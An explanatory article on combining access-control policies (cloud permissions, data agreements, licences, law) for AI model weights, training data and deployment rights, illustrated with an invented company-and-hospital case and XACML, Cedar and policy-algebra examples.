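# Layered access control for AI model weights, training data and deployment rights

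## What are the assets, and what counts as access to them?

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which thing. For an ordinary computer file, the operating system alone decides, by checking a list of permissions. AI models usually come under several sets of rules. A company may store a model with a cloud provider, train it on records borrowed under contract, build it on another firm's model under a licence, and sell it in a country with its own law on health data. The provider's rules, the contract, the licence and the law each have a different author, and each is a policy layer. Effective access is what a person or program can actually do to the model or its data under all the applicable layers combined. It can be much less than any one layer permits, and it is sometimes more than anyone intended.

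A hypothetical case shows how the layers accumulate. A company holds a base model, B (a general-purpose model on which others build), under a licence from its developer. A hospital has lent the company a dataset of patient records, D, under an agreement that allows certain named staff to use it for research. The company has since fine-tuned B on D, meaning it trained B further on that data, to produce a new model, M. An engineer at the company now asks to read D, download M, and serve M to a paying customer abroad.

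### Weights, data and the right to deploy

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. The most limited form of access is a query, in which a user types a question and the company's server runs the model and returns an answer, while the weights stay on the server. Fine-tuning goes further because it produces an altered model, though a developer can offer it as a service and keep the files to itself. Permission to read the weights is for practical purposes permission to copy them, because a program that can read a file can write the same bytes somewhere else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws this distinction between using a model and having its weights when it defines a closed-weight model as one that people can reach only through an application programming interface (API, a channel through which programs send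 requests to each other) or something similar.

People read training data, add to it, train models on it and delete from it, and these actions are more separable than one might expect. An engineer can start a training run on D without opening a single record, because the training program reads them. Someone who is allowed to add records but not read them can still do harm by planting bad examples in the training set. RAND's *Access Controls*, part of a security guide from the American research organisation, lists this attack, known as data poisoning, among the related threats. If the company deletes a patient's record from D, whatever M learned from that record remains in its weights until someone retrains it.

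Deployment rights are permissions to run a model for a given purpose, group of users and place, or to release it to others. The actions they cover are serving, selling, releasing and withdrawing the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* shows that trained weights can be published openly, or installed on the owner's premises or in a cloud and from there offered as a paid service or built into another product. A company can encrypt weights and data or lock them in a room because they are files, but a deployment right exists only in contracts, licences and statutes, and a person without one may still be able to run the model. Withdrawal also depends on the form of deployment. A company can quickly switch off a service, but *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, a position paper by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), points out that people can share a downloadable model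 worldwide and no one can recall it.

### Degrees of access

Developers can grant many levels of access between querying a model and holding a copy of it, and may offer different levels to different people. Kembery and colleagues describe access by the aspect of the model concerned (outputs, weights, code, training data), the style of access (sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying) and the group that receives it. The styles come from a 2023 study by Bucknall and Trager. The groups range from teams inside the company through governments, AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and researchers to the general public. They object to simpler vocabulary because people use "open source" for very different arrangements, and because even the more careful idea of a spectrum from closed to open suggests that what users can do grows steadily along it, which need not be true.

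Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts their access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. A black-box evaluator sends queries and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it assigned to each word fragment it produced, and allows fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access includes all of the model's internal values. Even black-box access can exceed what a paying user gets, because it may include a version of the model without its safety training, or a switch that turns off the filters on inputs and outputs.

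On this basis, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which also cover how much the evaluator learns about the model and how long testing lasts. The bottom grade for training data disclosure is a list of excluded topics, and the top grade is a detailed breakdown of the contents plus controlled queries against the dataset, but not a copy of it. They found no leading developer that had gone beyond the bottom grade. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls black-box access typical of most third-party evaluations, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

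Papers define white-, grey- and black-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, uses grey-box for what a business can see when it deploys someone else's model: its own logs, prompts, document stores and records of tool use, but not the weights. If the customer abroad built a product on M, it would have grey-box access by that definition and black-box access by Charnock and colleagues'. The forensics paper puts the model's owner at the white-box end and an outside regulator at the black-box end. The regulator depends on the owner's cooperation for anything deeper, so it can have a great deal of legal authority over a model but very little practical access to it.

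### Access that nobody granted

Suppose the company lets the engineer download M for testing but refuses permission to serve it. The engineer now has a file that will run on any suitable machine. The refusal still counts in law and under the employment contract, but it no longer technically prevents the engineer from serving M. In practice, giving someone a copy of the weights also gives them the ability to query the model without limits or logs, fine-tune it and deploy it.

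Weaker kinds of access can also lead to stronger ones. Kembery and colleagues warn that styles of access are not always distinct, since a user may extract information about one component through another. Charnock and colleagues write that an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and features of its architecture from the word-fragment probabilities that some services return. An evaluator with access to internal values and gradients (the signals that show how each weight would have to change to alter the output) might be able to reconstruct some of the model's layers, or even its weights. They think evaluators are unlikely to leak proprietary information, and they note that a developer can reduce the danger by keeping the weights on its own servers behind an API or by inviting evaluators on site. The successful attacks on production language models that Kembery and colleagues cite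 recovered only parts of a model, so query access exposes much less than a download does.

### Requests and the access matrix

A computer needs a request in a standard form before it can rule on it. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), which the US standards institute NIST published for federal agencies, uses four elements: the subject who asks, the object concerned, the operation, and environment conditions such as time and place. The subject may be a program acting for a person or organisation. In the third request of the invented case, the engineer is the subject, M is the object, serving is the operation, and the customer's location is an environment condition. Computers can check a clock or a location fairly easily. The hospital's agreement depends on purpose, which is harder to check because the storage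 system receives an identical request for D whether the engineer is doing research or preparing a product.

The classic way to record permissions is a table, the access matrix. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave a row to each "domain" (a user or program with its own set of powers) and a column to each object, and wrote in each cell what that domain may do to that object. Suppose, purely for illustration, that part of the company's matrix looked like this:

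| Subject | Dataset D | Weights of M | Serving program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named researcher | read | – | – |
| Engineer | – | – | edit |
| Serving program | – | read | – |
| Customer | – | – | call |

The engineer has no entry under the weights of M but can edit the serving program, which can read the weights. With a small change to the program's code, the engineer could send the weights anywhere. To find effective access, one has to follow such chains through the table.

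Some entries also let a domain change the table. In Lampson's scheme, a domain with "owner" access to an object can add any entry in that object's column, and a domain whose entry carries a "copy flag" can pass that permission on to other domains. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding survey of the field, Saltzer and Schroeder asked, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on.

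Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, so systems store it in pieces. A system can attach to each object a list of who may use it, called an access control list, or give each subject a set of unforgeable tickets, which Lampson called capabilities. An access control list on D makes it easy to find everyone who may read D, but finding everything the engineer can reach would require searching the lists on every object.

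### Roles, attributes and least privilege

Hu and colleagues explain that access lists go out of date because an owner adds a person before any particular request arrives, and the entry stays until somebody removes it. People who change jobs therefore accumulate permissions. Role-based access control reduces the work by granting permissions to a job, so an administrator decides once what an analyst may do and then assigns people to that role. This becomes difficult when a rule depends on more than the job. If access to medical records also requires recent privacy training and a certain location, the administrator needs a separate role for each combination, and the number of roles becomes unmanageable. Practitioners call this role explosion.

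Attribute-based access control replaces the fixed assignment with a rule that the system evaluates at each request, comparing properties of the subject, the object and the circumstances with the policy. In the guide's example, all nurse practitioners in a hospital's cardiology department may view the records of heart patients, so a new nurse with the right attributes gets access without anyone changing the rule or the records. In the invented case, the rule might let a subject read D if the subject is on D's list of named staff and the purpose is research. Hu and colleagues treat access lists and roles as special cases in which identity or role is the only attribute.

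The drawback is that somebody has to supply the attributes and keep them correct. Organisations often use different words for the same thing. The guide gives the example of a "Job Lead" at one organisation who needs access to files at another that recognises only a "Task Lead". The hospital's list of named staff may exist only as an annex to a signed contract, and no rule can use it until someone enters it into the company's staff directory.

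Whatever the notation, someone must still choose how much access to grant. The usual guide is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which says that every user and every program should work with the smallest set of permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from both accidents and abuse, and leaves fewer suspects to examine afterwards. An engineer who wants to check the quality of M's answers needs to query M but doesn't need the file. Saltzer and Schroeder paired the principle with a default of no access, because a fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone, who complains, while a fault in one that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed.

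### Deciding and enforcing

Hu and colleagues separate the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision. When the engineer's program requests D from the storage service, the enforcement point holds the request and passes it to the decision point. The decision point collects the relevant attributes, evaluates the rules and returns an answer, and the enforcement point then releases the data or refuses the request. NIST's standard on access decisions, which CSF Tools' *AC-24* reproduces, expressly allows the two points to belong to different organisations in distributed systems.

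In the invented case, the hospital decides who may use D, and the company's storage service has to enforce that decision. Someone must first translate the agreement into rules that a machine can apply, and the translation may lose some of the meaning, most likely that of the word "research". The service must also check every access, as Saltzer and Schroeder required. If it reuses an old approval to save time, an engineer the hospital removed from the list in the morning may still be able to use D that afternoon.

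Some layers have no enforcement point in software. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that outside mechanisms such as "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" can provide some of the protection. A licence deters misuse through the threat of a lawsuit, and a court acts after a breach. If the engineer copies M to a private laptop, the company's storage service cannot control that copy, and only outside mechanisms can restrain what the engineer does with it.

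### Five layers and three requests

Five layers could bear on the engineer's requests. In the invented case their contents are as follows.

| Policy layer | Read D | Download M | Serve M abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud permissions | A rule on the storage that holds D | A rule on the storage that holds M | A rule on who may start a service; nothing on who buys it |
| Company security rules | A rule on handling patient data | A rule on moving weights off company systems | Nothing, since the weights stay in place |
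| Hospital's data agreement | Named staff, for research | Nothing on models trained on D | Nothing on models trained on D |
| Licence for B | Nothing | Conditions on copying models made from B | Conditions on commercial use |
| Law | Health-privacy law | Nothing, unless M counts as patient data or the copy crosses a border | Law at home and in the customer's country |

Even the request to read D can't be decided without knowing whether the engineer is on the hospital's list and what the reading is for, and the cloud platform may have neither fact. If the engineer is not on the list, the answer is still unclear, because the agreement permits certain people to use D and could mean either that everyone else is forbidden or that it has no rule about them.

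The blank in the licence for B is harmless, since no one would expect that licence to mention a hospital's records. But the parties could disagree about what the agreement's silence on M means. The hospital could argue that training M was a use of D, so the limit to research also applies to the customer's use of M. The company could answer that the agreement governs records and M is not a record. A cautious security officer might refuse simply because no one at the hospital ever said yes. To give the engineer one answer, the company needs a combining algorithm, a fixed procedure that turns the answers of several layers into a single decision and specifies in advance how to treat a blank.

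## How are several policies combined into one decision?

Most work on combining algorithms starts from XACML, a standard language for writing access rules that a program can evaluate, published by the international standards consortium OASIS. The approved edition is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (OASIS, 2017). A draft successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (OASIS, 2026), keeps the same logic but no longer ties it to the XML file format. *On Completeness in Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (Crampton and Williams, 2016) calls XACML the most commonly used language of its kind. Data agreements and statutes aren't written in XACML, but anyone combining one with a cloud permission must still decide what answers a policy can give and what to do when two policies give different answers.

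### Four possible answers

An XACML rule has a condition and an effect, which is either permit or deny. If a request meets the condition, the rule returns its effect; otherwise it returns "not applicable". Sometimes the decision point cannot evaluate the condition because a database is down, an attribute is missing or the rule contains a mistake such as a division by zero, and the rule then returns "indeterminate". A policy groups several rules or smaller policies, specifies which requests it covers, and names the algorithm for combining their answers. Since a policy returns the same four answers as a rule, policies can be nested to any depth.

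*The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) gives an example based on a nursing home in Australia. One rule permits doctors to write in the medical records of their own patients, and another forbids them to write in anyone else's. A doctor who has treated a patient who is not their own in an emergency asks to update that patient's record. The permitting rule returns "not applicable" and the forbidding rule returns "deny", so the combined result is "deny". With only the permitting rule, the result would be "not applicable". Most systems would block the update in both cases, but the two results have different effects when combined with another policy.

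### Six combining algorithms

Deny-overrides returns deny if any policy denies. If none does, it returns permit when at least one policy permits and no policy that failed to evaluate might have denied. Permit-overrides reverses these roles, so a single permit outweighs any number of denials. First-applicable checks policies in order and returns the first result other than "not applicable". Only-one-applicable returns the applicable policy's result if exactly one policy applies, and indeterminate if more than one does.

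Deny-unless-permit returns permit if any policy permits, and deny otherwise. Permit-unless-deny returns deny if any policy denies, and permit otherwise. OASIS recommends both for the top of a policy structure because they always return either permit or deny.

Suppose that there are two policies and that one of them permits the request. The result then depends on the other policy's answer:

| Algorithm | Permit and deny | Permit and not applicable | Permit and indeterminate |
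|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Permit | Permit if the failed policy could only have permitted; otherwise indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable | Whichever comes first | Permit | Permit if the permitting policy comes first; otherwise indeterminate |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
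| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

All six algorithms give the same result in the middle column: if one policy permits and the other is silent, the request goes through.

Deny-unless-permit refuses requests that nobody has permitted, but when policies conflict, the permit overrides the denial. The name is misleading because it makes the rule sound cautious. A company that chose it as its default would let a cloud permission override an explicit refusal from the hospital.

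Only-one-applicable suits an organisation that has divided its assets among departments so that no two policies cover the same request. In the invented case it would fail constantly, because the licence for B and the law both cover M's sale. Crampton and Williams doubted that it was much use, and OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, a draft from 2024, removes it.

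### How an error can become a grant

Version 2.0 of XACML had only one kind of indeterminate answer. *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008) shows with a small example why one was not enough. Deny-overrides combines two policies. The first contains a forbidding rule that does not apply to the request and a permitting rule that fails with an error. The second permits the request. Version 2.0 denied the request even though no prohibition applied, because deny-overrides treated every failed policy as a denial when combining policies. If the failed rule had worked, it would have returned either permit or not applicable, and the combined answer would have been permit either way.

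Version 3.0 therefore records what the failed policy could have returned. Indeterminate{D} means it could have denied but not permitted, Indeterminate{P} means it could have permitted but not denied, and Indeterminate{DP} means it could have done either. In the example, the policy with the broken rule now returns Indeterminate{P}. Deny-overrides can safely combine that with the other policy's permit and return permit. If the broken rule had been a prohibition, the policy would have returned Indeterminate{D} and the combined result would have been Indeterminate{DP}, since the rule might have denied the request had it worked. According to Crampton and Williams, version 3.0 took this technique from Li and colleagues.

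The three values are used only inside the decision point, according to a reply in *Some Doubts On Indeterminate Result With 3.0*, a thread on a mailing list for XACML developers. The enforcement point receives a plain "indeterminate" and has to act on it. Li and colleagues describe three kinds of enforcement point in the standard. A deny-based one refuses the request whenever the answer is indeterminate or not applicable, and a permit-based one allows it in both cases. For the base kind, the standard leaves the behaviour undefined.

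Suppose the company has a rule against serving M to customers in certain countries, and the service that looks up a customer's country is down. The rule returns Indeterminate{D}, while the cloud platform permits the request. Deny-overrides combines these into Indeterminate{DP}, and a permit-based enforcement point then serves the model to a customer who may be in a forbidden country. Under permit-unless-deny, the decision point itself turns the error into an ordinary permit, so even the strictest enforcement point would let the request through.

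A requester can cause such an error on purpose. Li and colleagues mention a requester who proves membership of a club but leaves out the income figure that another policy needs, because membership is enough for access. The other policy then produces an error. That omission is innocent, but if the company lets requests through when a check produces an error, a customer in a forbidden country can get access by leaving the country field blank.

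### When a layer is silent

Crampton and Williams classify methods for combining two policies by how they treat "not applicable". If one policy returns "not applicable", a union-type method returns the other policy's decision, while an intersection-type method returns "not applicable". They proved that no combination of XACML's algorithms produces an intersection-type method. Each algorithm keeps a permit or deny when the other policy returns "not applicable", and nesting the algorithms does not change that. XACML can also supply a default decision, but a default only replaces "not applicable" with permit or deny.

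The intersection rule, under which every layer must permit the request, is slightly different because it treats silence as deny. A company can build this in XACML by wrapping each layer separately in deny-unless-permit, which turns silence and errors into deny, and then joining the results with deny-overrides. This loses the reason for the refusal, so the engineer gets the same "deny" whether the hospital objected to the sale of M or never considered it, even though the two cases call for very different conversations with the hospital.

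Suppose the cloud platform, the licence for B and the law in both countries all permit the engineer's request to serve M abroad. The security rules do not apply because the weights stay in place, and the hospital's agreement does not apply either. The five policies therefore give three "permit" results and two "not applicable" results.

The two rules give different results for the same documents and facts. Under deny-overrides, the engineer may serve M because three policies permit the request, none denies it, and nothing has failed. Under the intersection rule, the engineer may not serve M because the agreement doesn't address the request, which counts as a refusal.

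However, the intersection rule refuses far too many requests when it is applied to all five layers. The security rules don't mention the sale either, with good reason, so they would block it even if the hospital agreed. The rule would also stop a named researcher from reading D for research, because the licence for B doesn't mention a hospital's records. The rule therefore needs a list, for each kind of request, of the layers that must permit it. The company would leave the security rules off the list for serving M and the licence off the list for reading D. The hospital belongs on the list for serving M only if an agreement on patient records also governs a model trained on them, which is the point already in dispute.

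This dispute also arises under deny-overrides, which favours the company unless the hospital thought to add a prohibition before signing. Under the intersection rule with the hospital on the list, the company has to ask the hospital instead.

### An algebra of policies

A written formula can make such choices explicit. Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati (2000), in *A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies*, treat a policy as a set of permitted accesses, each a triple of subject, object and action. They define operations on these sets, of which four are basic for combining layers:

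| Operation | Formula | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | P₁ + P₂ | Anything that either policy permits | Each division of a company can let people through the main gate |
| Intersection | P₁ & P₂ | Only what both policies permit | Several departments share a patient's file, and all must agree |
| Subtraction | P₁ − P₂ | What P₁ permits, except what is in P₂ | A division revokes some permissions that head office granted |
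| Scope restriction | P^c | Only the part of P that meets condition c | A librarian can grant permission to read but nothing else |

Sets have no separate value for silence, since an access is either in the set or not. Whether a missing access blocks the request depends on the operation, so it blocks under intersection and has no effect under union. A denial becomes a second set, which someone subtracts. If G stands for the accesses that a layer grants and D̄ for those it prohibits, deny-overrides for the cloud platform and the hospital, errors aside, is

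(G_cloud + G_hospital) − (D̄_cloud + D̄_hospital)

and the intersection rule is

G_cloud & G_hospital.

The triple (engineer, M, serve) is in G_cloud and in none of the other three sets, so it is in the result of the deny-overrides formula but not in the intersection.

Bonatti and colleagues also show how to require consent for part of a policy and leave the rest alone. In their hospital example, the radiology, surgery and medicine departments each authorise access to their own data, and the hospital takes the union. Laboratory tests are an exception, because patients must consent to their release. The authors write this with an operation called overriding, which removes part of one policy and puts back only what a second policy also permits:

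(P₁ − P₁^c) + (P₂ & P₁^c)

Here P₁ is what the departments permit, P₂ is what the patients have consented to, and c selects laboratory tests. The paper proves from the definitions that nobody can read a test without both the hospital's authorisation and the patient's consent, whatever the individual policies contain.

The same formula fits the invented case if P₁ is the company's own policy and P₂ is the hospital's. The engineer may serve M if c selects only D, but not if c also selects every model trained on D. The company and the hospital therefore disagree only about the wording of c, which they could have settled when they signed the agreement.

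The hospital could even keep its list of approved people private, because the algebra allows a policy to be a black box that returns yes or no for each request. A central office whose approval is required can be treated this way. The company can work out the fixed parts of the formula in advance and send the hospital only the remaining question when a request arrives.

### How many algorithms are enough?

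Li and colleagues argue that no fixed list of combining algorithms will cover what people need, and give four examples that XACML lacked. Weak consensus permits a request if some policies permit it and none denies it, and reports a conflict if some permit and others deny. Strong consensus permits only if every policy permits, and denies only if every policy denies. Weak majority adopts the decision, permit or deny, that more policies return. Strong permit majority requires more than half of all the policies to permit, including in the total those that return no decision.

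Three layers permit the request to serve M and two are silent, so it would pass under all of these algorithms except strong consensus, which reports a conflict. If the law forbids the sale, two layers permit the request, one denies it and two are silent. Weak majority still permits it, because a cloud setting and a licence outvote the statute. Voting makes sense for a panel of reviewers with equal standing, but not for these layers, whose standing differs, so the availability of these algorithms is no reason for a company with five policy layers to want them.

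XACML lets users define their own algorithms. Li and colleagues object that it has no standard language for defining them, so programmers must build each new algorithm into every decision engine that will use it. They propose a small language, PCL, so that an engine would need to support only one notation. PCL can express both kinds of consensus but not majorities. It models the combination as a finite automaton, a machine that reads the answers one at a time and has a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot count an unlimited number of votes. Li and colleagues accepted this limit to keep the language simple.

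The standard's later history partly supports them. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* (2014) added an optional algorithm called on-permit-apply-second, which works like an if-then-else statement with one policy as the test. If that policy permits, the result comes from a second policy. If it denies or does not apply, the result comes from a third policy, if there is one. People had wanted to attach a condition to a whole policy, and version 3.0 had no direct way to do it.

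Another approach is to provide a few operators from which people can build every algorithm. A set of operators is functionally complete if it can produce every possible table of results. Leaving errors aside, two policies with three possible answers each give a table of nine cells, and each cell can hold any of three results, which makes 3⁹ or 19,683 different tables. Crampton and Morisset proved that PTaCL, an abstract policy language, can express all of them with three operators:

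- Negation (¬) swaps permit and deny and leaves "not applicable" alone.
- Deny-by-default (∼) turns "not applicable" into deny.
- Conjunction (∧) returns deny if either policy denies, permit if both permit, and "not applicable" otherwise.

In this notation, the intersection rule is ∼(p ∧ q). If the cloud platform's policy permits a request and the hospital's agreement doesn't cover it, p ∧ q gives "not applicable", which the deny-by-default operator ∼ changes to "deny".

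By this standard, XACML's list includes redundant algorithms and lacks some necessary operations. Crampton and Williams show that deny-overrides, permit-overrides and the two default answers are enough to build first-applicable and both "unless" algorithms. Even the full list cannot produce an intersection-type method or negate a decision.

Functional completeness guarantees that a formula exists for any table, but someone still has to find it. Crampton and Williams therefore propose a variant, PTaCL(E), in which a program can translate a finished table directly into a formula. An administrator would only have to fill in the desired result for each combination of answers. *D-algebra for composing access control policy decisions* makes a similar claim for a different set of operators. Crampton and Williams expected their approach to reduce mistakes by policy authors but left testing this to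 future work.

### When order matters

Deny-overrides, permit-overrides and the two "unless" algorithms give the same decision in whatever order a program evaluates the policies. With first-applicable, which Li and colleagues note is typically used in firewalls, the order can change the decision. If the company used first-applicable and put its cloud permissions ahead of the legal rules, every request that the cloud platform permitted would go through without a legal check.

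Order can also enter through nesting. Crampton and Williams found that first-applicable is equivalent to a combination of two algorithms that ignore order:

p first-applicable q = p permit-overrides (p deny-overrides q)

If p permits, permit-overrides returns permit. If p denies, the part in brackets is deny regardless of q, so the result is also deny. If p returns no decision, the result is whatever q returns. An administrator who uses only algorithms that ignore order can therefore still create a policy in which order matters.

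The standard also has "ordered" versions of deny-overrides and permit-overrides, which evaluate policies in a fixed order. They produce the same decisions as the ordinary versions, but they make it predictable which notices the enforcement point will receive. Notices are extra instructions that can accompany a decision, such as an order to log the request. A program that evaluates deny-overrides can stop at the first denial, in which case the enforcement point doesn't receive the notices attached to later policies.

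In the algebra, order matters for subtraction but not for union or intersection. The oncology division in the hospital example subtracts some clinical-trial permissions from the central administration's policy and then adds permissions of its own. Because the additions come second, they all remain. If the subtraction came last, it would remove any permission that the division had both subtracted and added.

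### When a new policy widens access

When the enforcement point refuses everything except an explicit permit, the combining method determines whether a new policy can narrow or widen access. Under the intersection rule, a new policy can only narrow access, because one more policy must permit each request. A new policy can also only narrow access under permit-unless-deny, although that algorithm starts by allowing everything. Under permit-overrides and deny-unless-permit, a new policy can only widen access.

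Under deny-overrides, adding a policy can either narrow or widen access. A new policy can never undo an existing denial, but it can turn "not applicable" into permit. Suppose no layer has a rule about serving M, so the engineer's request fails because nothing permits it. An administrator then adds a rule that lets engineers start any service in the company's cloud account. Since no one has prohibited the sale of M, the engineer can now serve it abroad, though the administrator may never have heard of M or the hospital. Under first-applicable, the effect depends on the new policy's position in the list. A policy at the top can reverse any existing decision, while one at the bottom decides only requests to which no earlier policy applies.

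With a permit-based enforcement point, adding a policy that denies a request can cause the request to be granted. If only one policy applies and it denies the request, the only-one-applicable algorithm returns deny and the request fails. If a second policy that also denies the request is added, the algorithm returns indeterminate because two policies apply, and the enforcement point lets the request through.

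Merging rules can do similar damage. Bonatti and colleagues describe a closed system, which grants only the accesses on a list, and an open system, which grants every access that is not explicitly forbidden. If an administrator puts both sets of rules into one program, the open system's rule also applies to the closed system's files. The hospital may never have written prohibitions for D, because its list of named staff was supposed to be enough. In that case, anyone in the company could read the records once the rules were merged.

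Scope restrictions prevent this, but someone has to write them. In the oncology division, access to experimental cancer treatments requires the approval of a clinical trials office, and a separate policy governs the cancer register. The paper proves that nobody can bypass the office as long as the register policy applies only to the register. Without that restriction, a single entry in the register policy could grant access to an experimental treatment, and the union of the policies would allow it without the office's approval.

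A denial can also be overridden when policies are combined at a higher level. Ramli and colleagues' nursing home uses deny-overrides within its patient records policy and within its medical records policy, but combines the two with permit-overrides, so a permit from one policy overrides a denial from the other. If the company grouped the hospital's agreement under "data" and its own sales rules under "products", and combined the two groups in the same way, a sales rule could authorise a use of D that the hospital had expressly forbidden.

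## Which rule should win when two rules conflict?

A company's choice of combining algorithm determines which rule wins when two conflict. Under deny-overrides, the prohibition always wins. Other principles favour the more specific rule, the newer rule or the rule set by the higher authority, and each works for some conflicts but gives the wrong result in others. A combining algorithm can't settle every conflict, because some don't consist of one rule permitting what another forbids.

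### Permissions, duties and harmful combinations

Suppose the cloud platform permits all engineers to read D and the hospital's agreement forbids it. These permissions are contradictory, but the storage service can refuse an engineer without breaking either rule, because the platform's rule allows engineers to read D without requiring it. A combining algorithm can therefore resolve this conflict, even though it can only permit or refuse a request.

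That solution doesn't work when two duties contradict each other. Suppose the agreement requires the company to delete D when the study ends, while a regulation requires it to keep the records it used to train M. The company breaks the regulation if the storage service permits the deletion, and breaks the agreement if the service refuses. XACML calls its notices "obligations", but Li and colleagues exclude them as unrelated to policy combining. The company has to find a way to satisfy both duties or persuade someone to waive one. It might delete the records and keep only a list of their numbers and dates, if the hospital and the regulator both agree.

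Two permissions can each be proper alone but harmful together. The engineer is allowed to train models and approve releases, so one person can train M and then approve it without anyone else checking for mistakes or sabotage. Each request gets a permit and no deny, so the algorithm has no conflict to resolve. Someone must first write a rule that connects the two actions, such as one that forbids people from approving models they trained. The approval request then gets both a permit and a deny, and deny-overrides can refuse it.

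### Four principles of precedence

Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon Web Services uses in its products, always applies deny-overrides, so a rule that forbids a request beats any rule that permits it. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Cedar* with a to-do list application in which all users except interns may create lists. The principle works best for absolute limits. A ban on serving M in certain countries holds however many permissions other teams add later, and whoever writes the ban doesn't need to know about those permissions.

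Letting bans always override permissions works badly for exceptions. Suppose a researcher is on a hospital's list of people approved to use its patient data, but also belongs to a group of contractors whom the company bars from all patient data. Adding a permission for the researcher has no effect. An administrator has to either remove the researcher from the group, which may change their access to other things, or weaken the ban for every contractor.

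A rule that forbids a sale also wins only if it works as intended. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. If a ban on certain countries fails because the customer's country is missing, Cedar ignores the ban, and any rule that permits the sale lets it through. XACML's deny-overrides would instead return "indeterminate". Cedar's validator, a program that checks policies in advance, rejects a rule that reads an optional attribute without first testing whether it is present. This prevents the error, but the sale may still go through, because a rule that applies "if a country is given and is on the banned list" doesn't apply to a customer who gives none. It is safer to forbid the sale unless the country is given and is on an approved list.

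One option is to let the more specific rule win. This handles exceptions well, since a rule that names the researcher overrides one about contractors. HCL Software's *Precedence rules used to resolve access conflicts at a target* describes a commercial product in which settings for an individual override those for a group, and denials win when several groups apply. But old exceptions can survive new restrictions. If someone gave the engineer personal permission to read D last year and the company now bars all engineers from patient data, the engineer can still read D.

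Sometimes neither rule is more specific, as when one bars a named engineer from a whole storage area and the other lets all engineers read a single file in it. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) calls this a two-dimensional conflict. Resolving it requires a second principle in addition to specificity.

One option is to let the higher authority's rule win, because large organisations need limits that local administrators can't exceed. AWS offers service control policies for this, which cap the permissions that anyone in part of an organisation can receive. But the people who set the caps may not know what access others need for their work, and one change can cut off a whole department. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Amazon runs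 on proposed changes to its own caps to check whether they would allow access that should never exist or remove access that applications need.

A cap can only take permissions away. If head office's permissions also outranked local refusals, a general approval of sales could override the objection of the team that knows the data. Ranking also requires a shared hierarchy, which the hospital, the developer of B and the cloud provider don't have. The hospital, for example, has final authority over D but can't decide the licence for B.

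One option is to let the later rule win. If the hospital issues a new list of named staff in June, it should replace the May list. But if an administrator grants all engineers access to all storage in July, that grant also overrides the hospital's earlier ban, which the administrator may never have seen. This option is safest when applied as narrowly as in Reeder and colleagues' experiment, where a new rule replaced an old one only if both covered exactly the same person or group and the same file or folder.

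When the same author wrote both rules, there is a good case for letting the newer or more specific one win, because the author probably meant it to amend the other. That assumption fails when one rule comes from a hospital and the other from a cloud administrator. Between layers with different authors, it is safer to let the rule that denies access win, provided that someone can grant exceptions.

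### Emergency override

The nursing home doctor needed such an exception to update a patient's record after an emergency. Many hospital systems provide an emergency override, often called "break-glass" access. The user declares an emergency and gives a reason. The system then opens a limited set of records for a limited time, logs everything and alerts a reviewer, who decides afterwards whether the access was justified.

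Because the review comes too late to prevent harm, an override suits cases where delay is dangerous and the harm it could cause is small or reversible. Suppose M starts recommending wrong doses at the customer's clinic one night, and the engineer on call needs logs that contain patient data. The company could give the engineer access to those logs for two hours, and could also let the engineer shut M down, since someone can restart it in the morning. Letting the engineer download M would be much harder to defend, because no reviewer can recall the copy.

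The arrangement also depends on reviewers examining each override. If they approve them all in bulk at the end of the month, a user who is refused access can get it with one extra click.

### Separation of duties and the Chinese Wall

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it. In its strict form, nobody may be both a trainer and an approver. A looser form lets people hold both roles but not approve a model they trained, which suits a small team better. The decision point then needs a record of who trained the model. If the engineer started the training through a shared account, the record identifies only the account, and the rule cannot be enforced. Two people who collude can defeat either form. Dual authorisation, which requires two people to agree to a single action, has the same weakness.

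The Chinese Wall rule applies to people who have seen a competitor's data. Brewer and Nash (1989) set it out in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* for analysts who advise rival firms. It groups datasets by owner, and places owners who compete with each other in the same conflict class. If H is the set of owners whose data a person has already read, that person may read a dataset belonging to owner o only if

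o is in H, or no owner in H is in the same conflict class as o.

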